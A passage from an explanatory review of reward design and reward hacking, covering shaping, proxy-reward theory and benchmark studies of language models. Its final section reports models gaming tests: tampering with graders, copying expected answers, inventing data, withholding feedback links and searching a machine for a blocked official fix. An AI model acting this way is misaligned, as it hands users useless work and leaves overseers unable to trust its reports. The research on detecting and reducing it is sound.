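The theorem covers all three ways of adding up reward from the first section. The discount γ(t) is part of the goal because it affects how reward is added up. A constant γ(t) below 1 gives discounted reward, γ(t) = 1 gives total or average reward, and γ(t) = 0 ends an episode.

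### Several objectives

The theorem doesn't establish whether people's goals satisfy the axioms. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that most real tasks involve conflicting objectives, and that a single number can't always combine them correctly.

Suppose a machine makes one bolt or one nut per step for ten steps. The owner needs them in pairs and so ranks plans by the smaller of the two totals, which makes five of each the best plan. If each bolt earns a reward of w and each nut earns 1−w, this plan earns 5, while making only bolts earns 10w and making only nuts earns 10(1−w). At least one of these is 5 or more, so no value of w makes the balanced plan earn more than both.

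Other kinds of reward don't help, because Skalse and Abate proved that if any Markov reward reproduces a ranking based on several expected returns, a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. The designer could instead include the number of unmatched parts in the state and reward each completed pair. This changes the goal slightly, because a coin toss between making ten bolts and making ten nuts gives five of each on average but earns no reward, since it never produces a pair.

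Silver and colleagues regard problems with several objectives as special cases that a general reward-maximising agent would also solve. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They add that an agent can adapt quickly when priorities change if it keeps its rewards separate.

Limits on behaviour raise a similar problem. Suppose an owner wants as many parts as possible but allows at most 0.5 breakdowns on average. Plan P makes 10 parts with no breakdowns, and plan Q makes 20 parts with one breakdown, so the owner prefers P. Now suppose there is an even chance of a power cut, which would prevent both production and breakdowns under either plan. P now averages 5 parts with no breakdowns, and Q averages 10 parts with 0.5 breakdowns. Q is now within the limit, so the owner prefers Q.

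The power cut affects both plans equally, so this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such limits don't always fit their notion of a goal. That explains why no reward function works, but the owner may still have a good reason to want a limit, such as a law or a contract.

Other designers may want to put avoiding disaster ahead of everything else, which violates continuity. The "Safety First" axiom in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) makes any lottery with a chance of disaster worse than any safe one. The reward then becomes a pair of numbers. The agent compares policies by the first, which concerns safety, and uses the second only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues show that optimal policies under such rewards keep many of the convenient properties they have under ordinary rewards, which isn't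 true when the designer sets a limit instead.

An ordinary reward can only give a disaster a large finite penalty. If the penalty is a million and running fast earns 1 extra, running fast is worthwhile whenever it adds less than a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. In a finite MDP, a large enough penalty makes the safest policies optimal, but the designer has to know how small the differences in risk between policies can be. An agent that gave safety absolute priority would give up any amount of output to reduce the risk by one in a trillion.

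### Risk

Many people would take a certain reward of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Silver and colleagues state that a single reward can represent such attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate prove that it can't, at least if the designer starts from a Markov reward and wants to replace its return with a standard risk-averse utility. For γ of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no other Markov reward can express a utility in which each extra unit of the original return counts for less than the one before.

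In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the designer subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward.

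The disagreement is partly about what counts as the state. If the state includes the total so far, the designer can set each step's reward to the increase in, say, the square root of that total. These rewards add up to the square root of the final total, which is a risk-averse utility. The overview *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a related approach that can express goals such as keeping a total within a given range. Silver and colleagues are therefore right about utilities of this kind if the designer may enlarge the state.

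Extra memory doesn't help if attitudes to risk violate independence, as in the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of a million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11 per cent chance too. Bowling and colleagues respond to human irrationality in general by saying that how people behave is a separate matter from how they would state their goals. This seems reasonable if people would correct their choices once they noticed the conflict, but less so if they would stand by both.

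### Values without a common measure

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared. It cites the philosopher Ruth Chang on values, such as happiness and justice, that may have no common measure. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs would choose either one if it paid slightly more, but someone who can't compare them might still be undecided after the pay rise.

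Economists have studied incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, since Robert Aumann's work in 1962. A single number can't represent these preferences, because any two numbers can be compared. An agent has to act even when its options are unranked, so a designer who writes a reward function has to decide in advance how much of one value to give up for another. The agent will apply that trade-off even if the designer has no settled view on it.

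Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want designers to know what the axioms exclude and to consider other ways of describing goals, such as constraints or logical formulas. They don't recommend giving up rewards. Markov rewards have a practical advantage, since methods such as value iteration rely on them.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Different reward functions can also express the same goal. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every return, and therefore the regret, by that number, without changing which policy is best. Adding a constant c to every reward raises every discounted return by the same amount, c/(1−γ), if the process never ends. But if the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, adding a constant can change which policy is best. In a maze where each step gives a reward of −1, adding 2 to every reward would make each step worth +1, so the agent would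 get a higher return by staying inside.

Designers often want to add rewards for intermediate progress, because an agent that is rewarded only at the end may take very long to learn anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do this without changing the optimal policy. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for every state, and adds

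γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Neighbouring terms cancel, as in the proof of the performance difference lemma, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on the policy. The returns of all policies from a given start therefore change by the same amount, so regret stays the same. If episodes end after a finite number of steps, a term with the potential of the last state also remains, so the designer sets the potential to zero in every final state.

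For the original machine at γ = 0.9, suppose the designer sets Φ(G) = 3 and Φ(B) = 0. The expected rewards become:

| State | Action | Original reward | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | careful | 1 | 0.7 |
| G | fast | 2 | 0.35 |
| B | repair | −2 | 0.7 |

From G, careful running is now worth 7 instead of 10, and fast running 4.59 instead of 7.59. The gap is still 2.41, but careful running now has the higher immediate reward, so even an operator who looks only at the next reward makes the right choice. This works so well because 3 is exactly the difference between the optimal values of G and B. A designer who doesn't know the optimal values has to guess a potential, for example from the distance to a goal. A poor guess may slow learning, but it can't change which policy is optimal.

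Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward for transitions that isn't a difference of potentials can make a suboptimal policy optimal in some MDPs. In a particular known task, other changes, such as reducing the reward for running the machine fast from 2 to 1.9, may still be harmless.

A simple bonus for progress can go wrong if the agent can collect it in a loop. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 whenever the machine returns from B to G, to encourage repairs. The reward for a repair is then −1 instead of −2, and as the first section showed, fast running becomes worth 10.69, compared with 10 for careful running. The best policy is now to keep breaking the machine and collecting the bonus for repairing it.

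With a potential of 1.11 in G and 0 in B, a repair still adds a bonus of 1, but a breakdown subtracts 1.11 and each step that the machine stays in G subtracts 0.11. Breaking and repairing the machine changes the return by −1.11 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.21, the same as staying in G for two steps, so the loop no longer brings any extra reward.

Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to run a fast marathon and, for motivation, rewards each improvement on the previous day's time. Unless slower days carry a matching penalty, the runner gets the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and then improving. The boat-race example in the next section has the same kind of loop.

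## When the reward is wrong: loss of true reward from optimising a proxy

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that had learned to play a boat-racing game. It got a high score by driving in circles to collect power-ups, without completing the course. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) list this example alongside cases from outside reinforcement learning, such as some universities rejecting their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings.

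Here the reward that the agent optimises is a proxy reward, which only approximates the true reward, the one that expresses what the designer wants. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the proxy by behaviour that the true reward rates poorly. We can measure the damage by regret under the true reward:

regret = J_true(π*) − J_true(π_proxy),

where J is the expected return, π* is an optimal policy under the true reward and π_proxy is an optimal policy under the proxy.

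In the earlier example, where the designer entered the machine's repair cost as 1 instead of 2, this regret was 2.41. Forgetting the cost altogether, so that a repair earns 0, leads to the same loss, because at γ = 0.9 fast running is then worth 6.90 × 2 = 13.79 under the proxy, compared with 10 for careful running. Any stated cost below about 1.22, or 61 per cent of the real cost, leads to the same loss.

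The regret also grows with the real cost of a repair, although the operator behaves the same way. If a repair really cost 20, the operator would lose 58. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that, under certain assumptions, optimising a proxy that leaves out part of what matters can make the true reward arbitrarily low.

The regret splits into two parts:

regret = [J_proxy(π*) − J_proxy(π_proxy)] + Σ [d_proxy(s, a) − d*(s, a)] × [R_proxy(s, a) − R_true(s, a)],

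where d_proxy and d* are the occupancy measures of the two policies. The first part is never positive, because π_proxy is optimal under the proxy. For the machine it is 10 − 13.79 = −3.79. The second part is 3.10 × 2 = 6.21, which comes entirely from repairs. An operator who runs the machine carefully never repairs it, so a designer who checked the proxy only on careful operators would find no error at all. And an operator who never discovered fast running would have a regret of 3.79 under the proxy but none under the true reward. Here, learning better makes the outcome worse.

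Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote flawed proxies for several simulated tasks and reported reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some of their runs, the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied language models trained on a learned reward model, using a separate "gold standard" reward in place of the true one. The gold-standard score first rose and then fell as training moved the model away from its starting point. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) note in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that the fall was smaller with larger reward models and more training data.

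Researchers often call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical measures that break down once policymakers use them as targets.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer can rule out such losses in advance. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

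J_true(π) > J_true(π′) but J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′).

Improving the proxy return can lower the true return only if there is a pair of policies where one has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than the other. Fast and careful running are such a pair when the designer forgets the repair cost.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable, because the proxy misses some differences but never reverses a ranking. If the designer rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although its true reward is lower.

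Ignoring differences in importance is also risky. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, it is worth more than the other two rooms together, but the proxy still gives those two the higher score.

Now suppose the robot can randomise. The designer rewards only cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but every room is really worth 1. A robot that cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6, and otherwise does nothing, has an expected reward of 1.2 under both functions. A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so the proxy is now hackable, although it was safe for deterministic policies.

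Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment. Over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is linear in its occupancy measure, so each reward function has a direction in which its return rises fastest. If a policy takes every action with positive probability, its occupancy measure lies in the interior of the polytope of possible occupancy measures, so a small step in any direction leads to the occupancy measure of another policy.

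Let u and v be unit vectors in the two directions, with an angle θ between them. If the directions differ, a step along u − v raises the first return and lowers the second, each in proportion to 1 − cos θ. The policies before and after the step are therefore a reversed pair.

The theorem still applies even if we consider only policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because each of these sets also contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

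Skalse and colleagues stated that for any finite set of policies there is an unhackable proxy that is useful, meaning neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. The machine shows why the condition matters, because it has only two deterministic policies and a proxy must rank them correctly, reverse them or make them equal.

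Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict, because it counts every reversal, however small or unlikely. It also counts policies with a high true return and a low proxy return, which training on the proxy will rarely find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Hackability therefore means only that some change of policy would raise the proxy return and lower the true return, and training may never make that change.

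One response is to count only large reversals. If the proxy reward is within δ of the true reward for every state and action, the two rewards cannot rank two policies in opposite orders with both gaps in value larger than δ/(1−γ). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies the same question for agents that plan with wrong transition probabilities. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each action's predicted distribution over next states differs from the true one by at most 0.01 in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute errors. Reversals larger than 1 are then impossible if 1/(1−γ) is at most 11, which holds for γ = 0.9 but not for γ = 0.99.

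### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why the true return can rise and then fall as a policy is trained on a proxy. Training moves the policy through the polytope of occupancy measures. In the interior, the policy can move straight in the proxy reward's direction, and the true return rises too if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's. When the policy reaches a boundary, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true return.

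The original machine has too few choices for this to happen, so suppose the operator can also leave it idle in G, which earns 0 and keeps it in good order. The possible occupancies now form a triangle, with always idling, always running carefully and always running fast at its corners. The designer has again forgotten the repair cost, and the operator starts by choosing among the three actions at random. If training follows the steepest path up the proxy, the returns at γ = 0.9 are:

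| Stage | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.70 | 6.09 |
| Operator stops idling | 12.59 | 8.36 |
| End, always fast | 13.79 | 7.59 |

In the first stage, the operator mostly replaces idling with fast running, which improves both returns. Once the operator no longer idles, the proxy return can rise only if fast running replaces careful running, which lowers the true return.

Real training doesn't follow the steepest path exactly, but Karwowski and colleagues expect most methods to come close. The path bends further away from the proxy's direction at each new boundary, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as training continues.

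To see how often the true return falls, they generated grid worlds, trees and random MDPs with up to 512 states, and gave them random true rewards. They made ten proxies for each true reward by mixing it with a second random reward in different proportions, then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,400 cases, which shows that the effect doesn't need a specially constructed task. But designers don't write rewards by mixing random numbers, so the figure is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail.

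*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, for any bounded true reward and under a mild condition on how optimisation shifts the proxy scores, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. This seems too general. Suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed and optimisation raises their average. If the true reward rises and falls in waves as the proxy score increases, its average will also rise and fall repeatedly as optimisation gets stronger. A single peak may be typical, but designers can't assume there will be only one.

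### Stopping before the fall

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping training before the true return falls. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. If the training path is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it may be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward's direction. Training should stop once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, because the next step could then lower the true return.

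The designer can find φ from how fast the proxy return rises. Per unit of distance travelled in the space of occupancy measures, it rises cos φ times as fast as it would in the steepest direction. Training should therefore stop when cos φ falls below sin θ.

For the machine with idling, the two rewards are 31 degrees apart, and the edge that leads to fast running is 74 degrees from the proxy's direction. These angles sum to 105 degrees, so the rule stops training when the operator stops idling, at a true return of 8.36. A designer who wrongly assumed that the rewards were at most 15 degrees apart would let training continue, and the true return would fall to 7.59.

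In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule stops as soon as any reward within the assumed angle might fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. It also requires occupancy measures, which are hard to estimate in large tasks. It seems most useful where a fall in true reward would do far more harm than a missed improvement.

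### Distances between reward functions

The angle θ belongs to a family of distances that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) introduced in *STARC*. Comparing two reward functions number by number would be misleading. Rescaling a reward changes its numbers but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and a very small reward is numerically close to its negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders.

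To compute a STARC distance, we first remove differences that can't affect the ranking, such as potential shaping. We then scale both reward functions to a standard size and measure how far apart they are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a version that runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. For the original machine, the distance is 0 if the stated repair cost is above 1.22 and 1 if it is below. If idling is allowed and the repair cost is forgotten, the distance is 0.27 when we apply the formula to the expected rewards R(s, a).

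Suppose training replaces a policy π with a policy π′ that has at least as high a proxy return. The loss of true return is then at most

U × (highest true return − lowest true return) × distance,

where the constant U depends on the environment but not on the two reward functions. There is also a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant, which at least one such pair of policies reaches. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

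The bounds cover all pairs of policies, including suboptimal ones. In the machine with idling, an operator could toss a weighted coin at the start and either run the machine fast forever, with probability 0.725, or idle it forever. This policy has a return of 10 under the proxy, the same as careful running, but its true return is only 5.5. The worst-case loss is therefore 4.5, compared with 2.41 for the policy that is optimal under the proxy.

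EPIC, a distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, doesn't have these guarantees. They designed it to work without the transition probabilities, so that a designer can compare two rewards once and use the result in many environments. But without them, EPIC also counts rewards for transitions that never happen, such as the machine breaking down after a careful step.

EPIC gives an upper bound on regret, but the bound is proportional to the size of the rewards rather than the range of possible returns. When rewards are large but all policies have similar returns, even the policy with the lowest return can satisfy the bound. EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, because two reward functions can have a positive EPIC distance and still rank all policies identically in every environment.

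In practice the difference is smaller than the theory might suggest. Skalse and colleagues compared about 49,000 pairs of reward functions in random MDPs and found a correlation with regret of 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. STARC distances are also hard to estimate in large tasks. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.90 when it should have been 0, while the estimate for a reward and its negative was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the reward functions in the expected order.

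Designers can also infer a reward from people's behaviour, which requires assumptions about how people act on their goals. Skalse and Abate used these distances to show that very small errors in the assumptions can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

People usually write a reward function with a certain range of behaviour in mind. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as everyone drives normally. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on this observation. It calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a chosen base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy achieves. This definition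 doesn't count harmless reversals, and it allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong in situations the base policy never encounters.

A high correlation doesn't prevent reward hacking. Suppose the base policy runs the original machine fast in 5 per cent of the steps in G, which is worth 9.83. Repairs are then rare, so a proxy that leaves out the repair cost has a correlation of 0.88 with the true reward. Optimising that proxy still leads to always running fast, which is worth 7.59.

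Laidlaw and colleagues limit the damage by keeping the new policy's occupancy measure close to that of the base policy. To see how, rescale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Then

proxy = r × true + √(1−r²) × error,

where the error also has standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. A new policy may visit states where the error is larger. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, however, its average error is at most √χ², with

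χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1.

Here μ and μ_base are the occupancies of the new policy and the base policy as shares of discounted time. Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(1−r²) × √χ²] / r,

with both gains measured per step in standard deviations. For always running fast, the proxy gain is 1.33 and χ² is 13.1. In discounted return, the bound allows a loss of up to 2.32, close to the actual loss of 2.24.

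Training then maximises the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². In this example, running fast more often adds a penalty larger than the gain in proxy return, so the operator keeps to the base policy. This prevents the loss but misses a possible improvement, because careful running throughout is worth 10.

The usual KL penalty for language models compares the probabilities of actions instead. This can fail in long tasks, where small changes in behaviour may add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy let the patient's glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties that compare action probabilities can guarantee a limit on the loss of true reward. For a chatbot that gives single answers, the two approaches are equivalent, because a whole answer counts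 as one action.

The χ² divergence also penalises unusual behaviour much more strongly than KL does. If a policy makes some behaviour 1,000 times more likely than the base policy does, each occurrence counts as log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 in the average that defines the KL divergence, but as 999 in the one for χ².

They tested these penalties on five tasks, in which optimising the proxy had the following effects:

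- In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars blocked motorway on-ramps to keep the average speed high.
- A policy for pandemic restrictions ignored their political cost.
- The insulin policy put saving money ahead of the patient's health.
- A language model optimised the score of a small reward model, with a larger one standing in for the true reward.
- A robot that should have watered tomatoes stood in a place from which all of them appeared to be watered.

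The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
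| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the insulin task, a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, so nearly all the improvement came from comparing occupancies instead of actions. For the language model, the two penalties gave similar results.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength using the true reward, which a designer normally can't do. They also found that the original program estimated the divergence poorly, so some of the trained policies still visited situations the base policy never encountered. Training the estimator for longer reduced this.

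Their own method trains the policy against the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. The guarantee becomes

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1−r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

This is the exact worst case, so it is never weaker than the earlier bound. But both bounds become positive at the same point, so they rule out reward hacking in the same cases. The condition resembles the early-stopping rule: two angles, one with cosine r and the other with cosine (proxy gain)/√χ², must add up to less than 90 degrees. For always running fast, the angles are 29 and 68 degrees, so neither bound rules out a loss.

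In experiments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's and remained competitive on the true reward. We would expect the first result, since their method optimises worst-case return. They still had to choose r by trying several values, because there is no principled way to set it when the true reward is unknown.

A designer who can get more information may do better to correct the proxy itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to update the proxy, and proves that, under its assumptions, optimising the repaired reward gives a true return at least as high as the reference policy's.

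### Rare behaviour with extreme scores

A KL penalty can fail even when it applies to occupancy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and shows that whether the penalty fails depends on how often the error is extremely large.

Suppose that, under the reference policy, an error larger than t has probability 1/t³. An error above a million has a probability of only 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy could raise that probability to one in 100,000 and otherwise behave like the reference policy. Its average proxy reward would rise by at least 10, while its true reward would hardly change. The KL divergence would be only about 0.0003, because the two policies almost always behave the same way. With rarer and larger errors, the policy could keep the same gain while the divergence shrank towards zero.

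A χ² penalty would prevent this failure, since the χ² divergence is about 100 million. The KL penalty works too if large errors are rare enough. If an error above t had a probability of e^(−t), the same gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit when the error and the true reward are independent, both have such light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit. They acknowledge that the two are unlikely to be independent in practice.

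*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that when errors are heavy-tailed, further optimisation of the proxy either becomes useless (the weaker case) or makes the true outcome worse (the stronger case). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines these cases formally without assuming that the error is independent of the goal.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The language model was so unlikely to write the best of these that using it 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and increased the reward by only about 0.02. Even where the dangerous policies exist, training may not find them. A reward with an upper limit, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rules out this failure, although the program that checks the answers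 can still be wrong.

The amount of information in the proxy also limits how far it is safe to optimise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits about the true reward. Without that many bits, the agent would do better to ignore the proxy. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a proxy with few bits can lead to better results than people achieve today.

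## Reward hacking and reward-seeking in language models

When a language model learns to program, its reward usually depends on whether its program passes a set of tests. Passing is only a proxy for solving the problem, and a model can sometimes pass without solving it, for example by copying the expected answers into its program or by tampering with the tests. The model then earns the full reward even though the program may be useless to the person who asked for it.

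### How often models exploit their tests

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data, tracing a fault through log files and speeding up a program. The models worked in a sandbox with tools for running commands and editing files. Thaman added no extra vulnerabilities, but left grading scripts and some of the grader's data within reach, as several public benchmarks do. One program checked the answers against hidden data and another searched the log of each run for exploits, so a run could produce a correct answer and still count as reward hacking.

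Exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 per cent. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

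The harder tasks offered the same shortcuts but took an honest solver about twice as many steps, and all 13 models cheated more on them. Cheating rates also jumped when Thaman chained five steps together. The fifth step was the first whose result the agent could not check for itself.

Thaman then closed the obvious gaps, mainly by protecting the grading files and limiting what the agent could read. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, a relative reduction of 87.7 per cent. The share of tasks solved hardly changed, at 83.2 per cent before and 82.8 per cent after. All these exploit rates are lower bounds, because the log search finds only the kinds of exploit that its rules describe.

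The two DeepSeek models share the same pre-training. V3 then learned mostly from worked examples, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone. The large gap in hacking between them suggests that reinforcement learning encourages it, although the models differ in everything that followed pre-training.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern in four pairs of models, each pair made up of a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. They used eight environments, five of which did not involve programming. In one, a customer-service agent could raise its ratings by withholding the feedback link from angry customers. In another, a data-entry agent could invent a summary of a missing article.

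Training raised the exploit rate by between 32 and 170 per cent, depending on the pair. The average increase was 43 per cent in environments without programming and 301 per cent in environments with it. Part of the increase may be due to greater ability, since some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the harder environments to cheat. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the error bars overlapped.

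### Telling models not to cheat

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a test of how instructions change the rate of reward hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| none | 80% |
| use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
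| do not cheat | 80% |
| do not reward hack | 70% |
| take no shortcuts, because the result will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

The table doesn't give the number of attempts, so the differences between instructions may be due to chance. But no instruction brought the rate below 70 per cent.

More specific instructions can work better. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exact exploit and forbade it, every model cheated less except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely cheated before. The cheating rate fell almost to zero in a sales task but only a little in the programming tasks. The effect is probably smaller in real use, because a developer can't forbid an exploit that nobody has thought of. Some models also cheated less when they were allowed to give up. When the data-entry agent could skip a task it couldn't do, the cheating rate fell below 3 per cent for every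 model except Grok, at 7 per cent.

Results for newer models are similarly mixed. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that asking for valid work did not reliably reduce cheating. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 8.3 percentage points more often with the instruction than without it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Most cheated less when the instructions described the planted weakness in more detail, perhaps because the description made the shortcut look like a trap.

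The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of model. On *BAITBENCH*, the cheating rates of seven agents ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, although earlier Claude models had the lowest rates in both of the studies above. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* also reports results for four models on two older benchmarks. The models cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task and a model can pass only by cheating, but on at most 2 per cent on EvilGenie. A model's cheating rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how often it will cheat elsewhere.

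### Do abler models cheat more?

Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests with probability p, an exploit passes with probability q, and any pass earns a reward of 1. Training then favours cheating when q is greater than p. If q is 0.6, training favours honest attempts when p is 0.9, but favours cheating if the task becomes harder and p falls to 0.3. Protecting the grader lowers q, which weakens the incentive to cheat.

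Greater ability raises both p and q. If a model improves from p = 0.3 to p = 0.7 on the hard task while q rises only to 0.65, it no longer gains by cheating. If q rises to 0.9 instead, the model still gains by cheating. On this simple account, more capable models could cheat more or less than weaker ones, depending on whether they improve faster at the task or at finding exploits.

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Rogero cites a report by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, in which more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench also found more cheating by more capable models, but with Claude models as the exception. In SpecBench, which uses long programming tasks, more capable models cheated less. In Thaman's results, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but their exploit rates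 were 0 and 11.8 per cent respectively. Differences in training seem to matter at least as much as ability.

There is more agreement that models cheat more when tasks are hard. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) studied this in Claude Opus 4.8 and eight other recent models, using 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects. In each task, the model had to plan a fix for a known fault. The official fix was not on the machine and the network was blocked, but nearly all the models looked for it anyway. They usually tried to solve the task honestly first, then searched the project's history when they got stuck, and sometimes went on to search the rest of the machine.

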